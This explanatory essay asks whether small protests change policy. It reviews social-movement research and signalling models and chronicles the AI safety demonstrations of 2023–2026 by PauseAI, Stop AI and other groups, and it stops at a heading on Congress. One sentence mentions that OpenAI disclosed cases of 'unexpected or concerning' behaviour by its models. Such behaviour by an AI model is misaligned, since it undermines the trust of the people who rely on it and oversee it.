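# Do small protests still change policy? Evidence from social movements and the AI safety demonstrations

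## What counts as a small protest, and what counts as an effect

Since 2023, small groups, usually of a few dozen to a few hundred people, have demonstrated against the development of ever more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). On 20 October 2026, for instance, about two dozen people stood outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". They wanted regulation by Congress and a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

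A small protest could have several effects, or none. A reporter might turn up, as KQED's did. An OpenAI employee on the way in might start to have doubts, or a congressional aide might read the story and conclude that voters care. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. Experts disagree widely about the effects of even large movements. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed a decade of research and found that some scholars credit movements with most important political change, while others think movements rarely matter much.

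### One gathering or a whole movement

A small protest is a gathering of a handful to about a thousand people at one place. The upper limit is a convention, and crowd counts are rough. On 17 September 2026, protesters marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) puts the crowd at about two dozen. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports "dozens", which could mean two or three times as many. Either number is tiny next to the 43,000 people in town for Dreamforce, the technology conference the marchers passed.

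The size of a gathering is a poor guide to the size of the movement behind it. The October protest outside OpenAI was one site of a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. The new non-profit Irreplaceable organised the walkout, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United. If every site had drawn two dozen people (an illustrative guess), the total would have been 1,200.

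That total matters when reading the research. In 2022, Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, looked mostly at "large" movements, meaning those with at least 1,000 active participants, including people who only donated or went to meetings. By that measure, the October walkout might belong to a large movement, although the gathering outside OpenAI was small. A study of a large movement can therefore partly cover many small protests added together, and its results may not hold for any one of them alone.

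Repetition is separate from size. Sustained protest is repeated action by one campaign, with the same demand, over months or years. Stop the AI Race, the group that organised the September march, was also a partner in the October walkout, and one of its organisers spoke outside OpenAI that day. These two protests in five weeks are a start towards sustained protest. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that organisers in Boston said they wanted more than a one-day protest.

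### The steps from protest to policy

Protesters who want a law are usually counting on something like this sequence:

1. Coverage: journalists report the protest.
2. Salience: people come to think that the issue is important, whatever their view on it.
3. Opinion: some people change their view.
4. Positions: politicians change what they say they support.
5. Bill: a legislator introduces a proposal.
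6. Law: the legislature passes it.
7. Enforcement: an agency or a court makes companies obey it.

David Green, one of the Boston organisers, described a version of this route on the day of the walkout. He said that polls show growing concern about AI, so politicians need to listen, a grassroots effort has to engage them, and then someone has to write policy that puts pressure on AI companies.

A policy outcome is a step that a government takes, such as a hearing, a bill, a law, a refused permit or a treaty. Newspaper stories and opinion polls are not policy outcomes. The September marchers sought a modest policy outcome when they urged San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also sought a much larger one, a global treaty to limit the capabilities of advanced AI. A protest could plausibly help bring about the city's declaration without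 having any effect on the treaty.

Success at one step does not carry over to the next, because different people decide at each. An editor wants a story, but a voter who reads it may already agree or may dislike the protesters. A legislator must also consider donors, a party and other bills, and a company that loses the vote can still go to court. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into agenda setting, the content of a bill, its passage and its implementation. In the studies they reviewed, protest was most influential during agenda setting. They add that the conditions that help a movement mobilise people often cause it trouble after the attention-getting phase.

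Suppose a campaign has an even chance at each of the seven steps, given success at the one before. Its chance of getting through all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. Real campaigns do not face equal odds at every step, and an issue on the agenda has better prospects than one that nobody discusses. Still, because the chances multiply, a movement can be good at getting into the news and have very little effect on the law.

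The steps can also occur separately or out of order. *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators' ongoing review of tactics for animal advocates, describes how the British group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023. Media attention, donations and sign-ups rose sharply. Right after the race, people who knew of the protest had more negative attitudes toward animals, but this association was gone six months later. The following year, the race's organisers changed a number of rules to protect the horses, though nobody has isolated how much the protest had to do with the changes.

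Salience and opinion are especially easy to confuse. A person can come to care more about AI without changing their position on it, and a politician may respond to either change. Some studies in Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* support the idea that protest changes political attitudes, while others support the idea that it amplifies preferences people already had.

### Gamson's two kinds of success

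The seven steps track what happens to a demand. The sociologist William Gamson, who compared a random sample of American movement organisations, also asked what happened to the group making it, and distinguished two kinds of success. A group gains acceptance when its opponents come to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It gains new advantages when the people it speaks for get what it asked for. A Senate committee's invitation to an organiser of the October walkout to testify would be a form of acceptance, while a statute freezing AI development would be a new advantage.

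Gamson calls acceptance without new advantages co-optation, as when an organiser gets a seat on an advisory panel that changes nothing. New advantages without acceptance are preemption, as when the government does what the protesters asked but continues to ignore them. A group that gets both has a full response, and one that gets neither has collapsed. Preemption is hard to study because politicians who act on a demand without acknowledging the protesters leave little on record to connect the decision to the protest.

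Later scholars have mostly dropped or modified the scheme, for reasons that Amenta and colleagues set out. Democratic governments recognise protest groups almost routinely, so acceptance is a weaker sign of success than it seems. Asking whether a group achieved its programme works well for a movement with one goal, such as votes for women, but badly for one with far-reaching goals. If a campaign for a worldwide freeze ends with a law requiring AI companies to report accidents, it has failed by its own standard but may still have changed policy. Researchers can also wrongly credit a movement with changes it wanted but that happened for unrelated reasons. A campaign can also cause a backlash, meaning a loss of support for the cause or new restrictions on it.

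A better measure of a protest's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the protest. This includes partial wins and backlash, and excludes victories that would have come anyway.

### Why correlation misleads

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a protest, so they have to estimate it. Comparing places that had protests with places that didn't is a poor method, because people protest where they already care about the issue. If a city has a rally in May and a sympathetic council vote in November, it may have been moving towards that vote since January, and the rally may have been another result of the same growing support. An analyst who concludes that the rally caused the support has missed this reverse causation.

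A third event can also cause both a protest and a policy change. Africanews reported that the San Francisco march in September came amid renewed debate about AI safety, after OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. If a legislator had introduced an AI bill that week, the disclosure alone could have explained both the bill and the march. Green's remark in Boston suggests that public concern was already growing when the students walked out, so that concern could likewise have led to both the walkout and any policy change that followed.

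Comparing the same place before and after a protest does not solve the problem. The best-known British example is Extinction Rebellion, a climate group whose protests coincided with a rise in the share of people who called the environment the country's most important issue. Social Change Lab put the potential rise at 10 percent within months and thought the group may have played a key role. But earlier in 2022 it had warned that the rise alone was not enough to show that the protests caused it.

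Researchers have three main ways around this.

A natural experiment uses a chance event, most often rain in studies of protest, in place of random assignment. When protesters plan rallies across a country for the same day, unexpected rain keeps people at home in some towns but not others, regardless of what those towns thought of the issue. If the dry towns later vote differently, the rallies are the most likely reason. The method fails if rain affects votes in some other way, so careful researchers check whether rain on other dates appears to have the same effect.

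The second design compares changes over time in places with more and less exposure to protest. If support for a freeze rises by 6 points in cities that had a rally and by 4 points in similar cities that had none, the estimated effect of the rallies is the 2-point difference. This estimate is valid only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rallies. That condition fails when organisers choose cities where interest is already growing faster.

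In a survey experiment, researchers show a news report about a protest to randomly chosen respondents, show the rest something else, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment rules out reverse causation. However, Animal Charity Evaluators note that reading about a disruptive protest may not provoke the same feelings as experiencing the disruption. A more basic problem for studying small protests is that the experiment guarantees an audience, which two dozen people on a pavement may not have.

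None of these designs works well for studying a national law. Rain varies across thousands of counties, and respondents are cheap to recruit, but the United States has only one Congress, which either passes a freeze or does not, so researchers have no other Congress to compare it with. Evidence on policy therefore comes more from state legislatures, the votes of individual politicians and case histories.

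### What one review concluded in 2022

That difference is visible in the first draft of a literature review that Social Change Lab published in March 2022. It gave each claim about protest a confidence rating:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Protest can have significant short-term effects | Strong |
| Protest can work in North America and Western Europe | Strong |
| Protest can affect votes and election results | Medium |
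| Protest can influence public opinion | Medium |
| Protest can influence public debate and media narratives | Medium |
| Protest can influence policy | Low (mixed evidence) |
| Protest can influence what policymakers believe | Low (little evidence) |
| Protest can work in the Global South | Low (little evidence) |
| Protest can have significant long-term effects on opinion and debate | Low (little evidence) |

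These labels are based on the number of studies that supported a claim. A claim was "low" if up to two studies supported it or the results were mixed, "medium" if three to six did, and "strong" if seven or more did. So "low" for policy means that researchers had found little evidence of an effect or had disagreed, not that they had measured the effect and found it small.

One reader of the group's fuller report, which came out later the same year, objected to counting supportive studies. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, the reader argued, about 50 would seem to show that it works at the usual threshold of statistical significance. James Ozden, one of the group's researchers, replied that the share of studies in support mattered. Of five sound studies on voting, four had found significant positive effects and the fifth had found them in some contexts. That is a fair answer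 for voting, but less so for policy, where the results were mixed. Ozden had also worked on strategy for Extinction Rebellion and directed an animal-rights protest group, which is relevant when weighing the group's judgement calls.

In the fuller report, the researchers are 40 to 60 percent confident that protest can bring a small positive change in policy, and 60 to 80 percent confident that it can bring a small positive change in opinion.

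Hardly any of this research isolates small protests. Social Change Lab chose unusually influential movements because it wanted to know what protest can achieve, and it said that most protest movements have little success. Twelve years earlier, Amenta and colleagues had described the academic literature as mainly case studies of the largest movements. Such cases can show that protest sometimes works, but not how likely a protest by two dozen people outside an office is to succeed.

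Those odds would be hard to measure directly. A typical national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and no one expects a single rally of that size to move a country's opinion by 3 points. Such a poll would almost certainly produce a null result (no detectable effect), whether the rally had achieved nothing or had won over several thousand people.

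## The demonstrations against frontier AI since 2023

Most AI demonstrations since 2023 have been about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The first group to protest against it regularly was PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. An open letter that March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in AI development and inspired the group's name. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

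PauseAI's first public action, according to its *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May 2023. Volpicelli (2023) reports in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* that five people took part, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, particularly the EU, to organise a summit on AI risks and to pause AI development until they were prepared.

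PauseAI also listed 15 protests between 19 May 2023 and 12 February 2024. Two of them, at Google DeepMind in London and at OpenAI in San Francisco, are dated in the days before the Brussels protest, so it is a little unclear which protest came first. Six of the 15 were in London. For the one outside the British government's Office for AI on 29 June, PauseAI (2023) asked volunteers to urge Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to take the lead on a pause.

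After that the group timed many of its protests to international AI summits. It protested at Bletchley Park in November 2023, organised protests in 13 countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the Paris summit of February 2025. In June 2025 it held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office, over safety commitments it said the company had broken. This was almost certainly the protest that Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later said attracted "just a few dozen people".

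### The other groups and what they want

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 after a dispute over civil disobedience. Both had been involved in PauseAI, which rejects the tactic they wanted to use. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. Stop AI wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, while PauseAI would let development resume once someone had shown it to be safe.

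Stop AI's best-known tactic is blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members for doing so. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group's own explanation from 2024, says the blockades are meant to show worried members of the public that they too can act. On its website, as quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the group argues that non-violent movements can win quickly if enough people cooperate. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

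Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, leads Stop the AI Race. The group's website makes a single demand, quoted in Financial Express (2026), that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Because the pause is conditional, a company could agree to it today and keep working until its rivals agreed too. The group also wants an international agreement that covers China. Under its proposal, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, people could keep using existing AI systems, but companies would stop training larger ones and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. The group itself has held only marches and rallies.

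Pull the Plug, a British group that was new in early 2026, worries more about the AI already in use than about future superintelligence. It wants democratic oversight and regulation. Its *Let People Control AI* describes the group as a "non-violent grassroots movement", which leaves open whether it would break the law, since Stop AI also calls itself non-violent and blocks doors.

QuitGPT is a legal boycott campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Irreplaceable, which called the October walkout, is the newest of the larger organisations. According to KQED, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026 to win federal legislation. Its slogan is "Freeze AI Now". A walkout may break school or employer rules, but it is not normally illegal.

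### The marches of 2026

Until 2026, a good turnout for an AI protest was a few dozen people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led several hundred people through London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. They also wanted the British government to do more, because it had promised to make AI safety a priority but had passed no new law. Afterwards, people stayed to discuss how AI should develop, in the style of a citizens' assembly.

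Stop the AI Race held its first march in San Francisco three weeks later, on 21 March, going from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stop AI, which uses quite different methods, also took part. For the second march, on 11 July, Stop the AI Race replaced xAI with Google DeepMind on the route. Hunter's photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) show a blue banner reading "AI is not inevitable" and a giant "Pause AI" sign below OpenAI's headquarters. The crowd included students, long-time residents and people who work in AI. Aleesa Carbo, a marcher on a training programme for AI safety researchers, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could encourage people to contact their representatives.

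Africanews reported that protesters at the third march, on 17 September, also urged OpenAI and Anthropic staff to quit and push for internationally agreed limits. Irreplaceable's walkout followed on 20 October.

On 14 November, Stop the AI Race organised simultaneous rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Berlin and Montreal, aimed at Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen a few days later. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the protesters demanded a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* announced a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human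 Rights.

On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and protesters gathered outside the exchange in New York and the company's headquarters in San Francisco. El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reports several arrests in New York. One of the groups in San Francisco, Ban RSI, wants a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human intervention. Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that some signs there read "RSI - Really stupid idea".

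The most recent large marches were in Europe. PauseAI UK marched in London on 21 November to demand a pause in advanced AI development (Yeni Şafak, *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). On 5 December, Pull the Plug led the "March Against the Machines" from the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK among the march's supporters.

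A crowd also gathered that day on Medborgarplatsen, a square in Stockholm. *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* (Johansson, 2026) reports that they wanted Sweden's new government to do more to control the development of AI. Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar* quotes one of the initiators, the memory champion Jonas von Essen, as saying that people may not get many more chances to demonstrate before it is too late to change course.

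The table gives the turnout at the main events of 2026. Where two counts differ, it gives the lowest and the highest.

| Date | Place | Led by | Only or lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak: Transformer | "Thousands": a volunteer from Extinction Rebellion |
| 21 Mar | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200: the organiser | |
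| 11 Jul | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200: Hindustan Times | About 400: Financial Express |
| 17 Sep | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen: Torrez | "Dozens": Africanews |
| 20 Oct | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen: KQED | |
| 14 Nov | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150: La Nación | |
| 14 Nov | Paris | Stop the AI Race, Pause IA | About 100: an organiser | |
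| 19 Nov | New York | Several groups | About 30: El Badil | |
| 19 Nov | San Francisco | Ban RSI and others | About 90: El Badil | |
| 21 Nov | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds": Yeni Şafak | Roughly 1,000: ETV Bharat |
| 5 Dec | London | Pull the Plug | "Hundreds": Anews | |
| 5 Dec | Stockholm | Jonas von Essen and others | Several hundred: Omni | Up to 800: Johansson |

### How far the head counts can be trusted

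The counts differ most for the February march in London. PauseAI reported more than 300 people, close to Transformer's estimate, and the group's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives around 300. Pull the Plug said 500, but that was for the whole day, including people who came to the assembly. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer who marched, gives "thousands". That would mean at least 2,000 people, nearly seven times Transformer's figure and far more than any other account gives. One of the two main organisers agreed with the reporter, and the outlier came from a sympathiser, so organisers do not always exaggerate.

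Two Indian newspapers, both relying on coverage from San Francisco, gave different crowd sizes for the July march there. Hindustan Times took its figure of "over 200" from the San Francisco Chronicle, while Financial Express reported about 400. Hunter, who was there, wrote "hundreds", which fits either number.

Some attendance figures have only one source. The figure of about 100 for Paris comes from Clémence Peyrot, who runs PauseAI's French branch. The figure of "nearly 200" for 21 March comes from a post by Trazzi announcing that he had organised the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Three weeks earlier, PauseAI had claimed the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Both claims may well be true, since previous protests were so small.

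The size of the London march of 21 November is less certain. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of people, which could mean 200 or 900. Two weeks later, ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) mentioned the higher figure, about 1,000, in passing in a report on the December march. If that figure is right, the November march was the largest of these gatherings, though still at the upper limit of what counts as a small protest. Johansson's "up to 800" for Stockholm is a maximum, but even a somewhat smaller crowd would have been larger than any count for San Francisco.

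Turnout in San Francisco also probably depended on the day of the week. The marches in March and July and on 14 November were on Saturdays and drew between 150 and 400 people. The September march, the October walkout and the protest at Anthropic's listing were on weekdays, when most people have work or classes, and drew between two dozen and about 90. The drop from July to September may therefore reflect the change from a Saturday to a Thursday rather than a shrinking movement.

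### From extinction to jobs, water and corporate power

The five protesters in Brussels were worried about human extinction. For some time, people with that worry had little to do with other critics of AI. Transformer distinguishes between safety campaigners, who fear existential threats to humanity, and ethics campaigners, who care about harms that are happening now. The February march in London was an attempt to bring the two camps together. PauseAI advertised it as the first coalition march of AI activist groups, with "different concerns and perspectives on AI".

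Pull the Plug brought a long list of concerns to the coalition. On its page for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group objects to misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and says that marginalised people feel the effects most. People signing up can choose a bloc to march with, such as climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student. More than 30 organisations worked with the group on that march, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Opponents of local data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. Jacqueline, a bookkeeper, told ETV Bharat that AI was already affecting jobs, farmland and water, while the wealth went to those at the top. Another marcher, Gigi El-Halaby, described AI as "really representative of corporate power".

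In the United States, too, the July marchers in San Francisco mentioned rising rents and job cuts as well as existential risk, and by September some were also worried about data centres' energy use. In New York in November, protesters combined a call to freeze AI with calls to end wars and to abolish the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Irreplaceable was a broad coalition from the start. Its partners include Women's March, Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Irreplaceable still gives the risk of extinction a prominent place in its case for a freeze, but mainly by quoting employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who think that AI might kill everyone. It then turns to jobs, the climate and surveillance.

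At PauseAI's November march in London, the protesters who spoke to the Turkish news agency Anadolu still talked mostly about superintelligence and human extinction. Chris, 33, said that cyber security also mattered but was a separate issue, and called for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had marched together in February, but in the autumn they led separate marches two weeks apart, and the two crowds gave rather different reasons for attending.

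What nearly all the groups now have in common is the demand that governments, and not the companies, should decide how AI develops. "It's not too late to regulate" was on placards in San Francisco in July and again in London in December. Most of the groups also want something to stop, but they do not agree on what:

- PauseAI wants to stop the training of frontier models until someone can show that it is safe.
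- Stop AI wants to stop AGI for good.
- Stop the AI Race wants a treaty against superintelligence.
- Ban RSI wants to outlaw self-improving systems.
- Irreplaceable wants a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set the rules.
- Marchers at Pull the Plug's December demonstration wanted a halt to new data centres.

These demands would need different laws. A government could refuse permission for every new data centre and still let companies train more powerful models in the ones they already have. It could also ban self-improving AI without protecting bookkeepers' jobs.

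## Protest as a signal to politicians

A politician who sees a march against AI probably already knew that some people dislike AI. It would be more useful to know how many others feel the same way and whether they care enough to vote on it. Polls only partly answer this, because telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes no effort. Marching takes up a Saturday, which makes it a costly signal, an act that conveys information because people who cared less would not make the effort.

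Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Roughly, it works like this:

1. A political leader has to decide whether to change a policy, but does not know how widely people share the grievance against it. Each citizen has some private information, such as how much the policy has hurt them.
2. Citizens choose whether to protest. Protesting is costly, and they would benefit from a better policy even if they left the work to others. Some people still have reason to go.
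3. The leader looks at the turnout, subtracts the people who would have come anyway, and changes the policy if the number left over passes a threshold.

The leader subtracts from the turnout the people Lohmann calls extremists, meaning those with very strong preferences, however politely they behave. Some of them protest regardless of what they privately know, to push the decision their way. Moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home because the outcome matters too little to them to justify the time. The remaining protesters, the "activist moderates", turn out because of what they have learned, so only their presence is informative.

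The size of a crowd can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a leader will change a policy if at least 100 moderates seem to have joined a protest. In a city where 150 devoted campaigners attend every protest, a march of 200 suggests that only 50 moderates joined, so the leader does nothing. In a town with 20 such campaigners, a march of 130 suggests that 110 moderates joined, so the leader changes the policy. The smaller march succeeds because it exceeds the turnout the leader expected by a wider margin.

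### A worked example

The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 30 percent chance that concern about AI is broad, and a 70 percent chance that it is narrow. A group announces a march. The politician believes that 200 people will turn up with probability 60 percent if concern is broad and 20 percent if it is narrow. On the day, 200 people turn up. By Bayes' rule, the politician's new belief that concern is broad is:

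(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56 percent

A politician who needs to be more than half sure before supporting a bill would now support it. But if the 200 protesters are devoted activists who would be equally likely to turn up either way, the politician's belief stays at 30 percent.

Announcing a march can also hurt the organisers' cause. If the 200 people do not turn up, the politician's belief falls to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18 percent, which is lower than if the march had never been announced.

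A second march of 200 people would raise the politician's belief from 56 to 79 percent if it were independent evidence. But if the same 200 people came back, the politician would mostly learn that they were persistent.

The effect also depends on what the politician thought beforehand. After seeing the first march, someone who started at 5 percent would rise only to 14 percent, while someone who started at 50 percent would rise to 75.

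In this model, the public may be discontented even when turnout is small because, as Lohmann points out, protests do not reveal all the information held by people who do not take part. A million people could be mildly worried about AI without any of them attending a protest.

### Five hundred marchers or five thousand

The leader in Lohmann's model is perfectly rational and cares about one thing, which may not be true of real politicians. The sociologist Charles Tilly offered a looser account, in which protesters gain influence with people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he shortened to WUNC. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens, united ones want the same thing, and committed ones look unlikely to give up.

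Tilly's idea was widely cited, but *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) was the first study to test it, using Belgian politicians. Between March and May 2015, researchers visited national and regional politicians in their offices with a laptop. Of those they contacted, 65 percent took part, a high rate for politicians. The 269 participants included 12 ministers and six party leaders.

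Each politician watched two fictional television news items, about a minute long, with the public broadcaster's logo. Every clip covered a demonstration in Brussels for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure, but the researchers varied how the protest looked and what the voiceover reported about it. They also varied the diversity of the crowd, which had no significant effect. Five features with two versions each made 32 clips.

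After each clip, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Two questions measured salience (whether the protesters had caught their interest, and whether they might mention the protest to colleagues). Two measured position (sympathy and agreement with the protesters). The last two asked whether they would consider taking a public stance or formal action, such as a question in parliament. The table gives the change in the average rating when a feature went from low to high. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

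| Feature | Low version | High version | Salience | Position | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm and peaceful | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.38 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Unity | Various demands, including peace in Syria | One clear demand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500 | More than 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, another planned | 0.18 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.16 (n.s.) |

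Numbers and unity were the only features that affected all three ratings, and their effects were about equal. Commitment had a marginal effect on salience (p = 0.063), which came entirely from politicians being more willing to mention the protest to colleagues. They did not find the protesters any more interesting. A protest high on all four features scored 6.4 on position, compared with 5.3 for one low on all four. The gap for intended action was also 1.1 points, from 4.2 to 5.3, and the gap for salience was a little smaller.

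These effects are small compared with those of the politicians' existing beliefs. The predicted position score was 8.59 for a French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist with the most favourable views, and 2.39 for the opposite kind of politician. That gap of about six points is more than five times the gap between the best and worst protests. Still, asylum was already a bitterly contested issue in Belgium, so it is a little surprising that a one-minute clip moved anyone's position on it. Wouters and Walgrave also tested 48 combinations to see whether the features worked better on some politicians than others. They found no significant differences, so left and right seem to have read the signals in much the same way.

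The clips varied expectations and footage along with crowd size, which greatly limits what the experiment can show about small protests. The voiceover described the 500 marchers as far fewer than expected and the 5,000 as far more, and the pictures changed from gaps in the crowd to aerial shots of a packed street. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the politicians responded to the size, the surprise or the footage. In Lohmann's model, surprise is what counts, so a march of 500 when everyone expected 50 might have had quite a strong effect on them.

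The experiment also had no control group of politicians who saw no protest. Every politician watched two protests, so the experiment compares strong protests with weak ones. It does not show whether a weak protest is better than none, which is the main question for organisers of a two-dozen-person rally. A disappointing protest could even lower a politician's opinion of the cause, as the 18 percent in the worked example suggests.

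The politicians' position scores were 0.61 points lower after the second clip than after the first, whichever clip came first. This drop was larger than the increase from any single feature. Wouters and Walgrave suggest that the novelty may have worn off. Watching two clips within minutes is very different from seeing two marches months apart, so the result does not show that sustained protest backfires, but it does not support the idea that repetition automatically helps either.

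### Ten protesters or five hundred

*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024) is more relevant to small protests than the previous experiment, because it used a march of 500 as the larger protest rather than the smaller one. In spring 2023, 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels each read a short description of a protest about affordable housing in their own municipality. The crowd was either 10 people or 500. The protesters either chanted peacefully or had some members squatting in an abandoned house and disturbing the neighbours. They asked either for a specific measure, turning a vacant office space into affordable housing, or more generally for an end to the housing crisis.

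The politicians then rated how likely they were to respond in each of six ways, and could rate more than one as likely. Three were responsive: listening to the demands, offering to meet the protesters, and getting others in their party to listen to the arguments. The other three were avoiding a hasty response, wanting police to secure the site, and wanting police to arrest troublemakers.

Having 50 times as many protesters made no significant difference to the three responsive reactions combined. Politicians were not significantly more likely to listen or suggest a meeting, but they were more likely to raise the issue within their party, less likely to ignore the protest, and keener to send the police.

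Leuschner calculated that 782 respondents would give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and it had more respondents than that. The null result on overall responsiveness is therefore fairly informative, although it does not prove that protest size has no effect.

Peacefulness mattered more. It raised the combined score by 0.25 points and increased all three responsive reactions, especially listening. Making the demand specific had no clear effect.

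Politicians may have cared so much about peacefulness and so little about size because they respond to people who might vote for them. Leuschner asked them to guess what share of the protesters were their own voters. The average guess was 33 percent for the peaceful protest and 25 percent for the disruptive one. The larger crowd raised the guess by only 2.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. Left-wing politicians expected about as many of their voters among the squatters as among the peaceful protesters, and they were about as willing to listen to either group. These results fit this explanation, but the question about voters came last, so some politicians may have made their guesses fit their earlier answers.

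The two Belgian experiments seem to disagree about the effect of crowd size, but they differ in so many ways that both could be right. One showed national and regional politicians a film of a crowd that was larger or smaller than expected. The other gave local politicians a sentence stating the number of protesters, and 10 people with a housing problem are a normal group for a town councillor to meet. In both experiments, larger crowds made politicians more willing to discuss the issue with colleagues or take it further in public. It is less certain that larger crowds also make politicians agree with protesters, because only the film experiment measured agreement. Neither experiment had a comparison group without a protest.

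For *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, Leuschner (2024) surveyed 1,124 local politicians in Sweden between November 2023 and January 2024 about a protest over school funding. The crowd always numbered 100, but its demands and members varied. The protesters demanded either more investment in public schools and fewer independent ones, a left-wing position in Sweden, or more school choice and investment in independent schools, a right-wing one. They were mostly young or mostly old, mostly women or mostly men, and from a neighbourhood of mostly Swedes or mostly people with a migration background.

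Politicians' responses depended heavily on whether they shared the protesters' view of schools, but not clearly on whether they shared their age group, gender or migration background. The interaction between the politician's political camp and the protesters' demand was 1.44 points on a responsiveness scale from 1 to 5. Most of this came from the left. Left-wing politicians were very willing to take up the left-wing demand with their party or in the local assembly, but did little for the right-wing one. Right-wing politicians were less responsive overall and distinguished less between the two demands. Leuschner thinks this is because more of them consider protest a poor guide to political decisions. The right-wing demand was also less popular among right-wing politicians than the left-wing demand was among left-wing politicians, so the two demands were not quite equivalent.

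For a crowd of 100, then, whether the politician already likes the demand seems to matter far more than anything visible about the marchers. This doesn't fit the signalling model well, because if politicians mainly wanted to learn what the public thinks, they should learn at least as much from a protest they disagreed with as from one they agreed with.

### What happened in Congress

Experiments measure what politicians say they would do. Votes are harder evidence, although it is much more difficult to tell what caused them.

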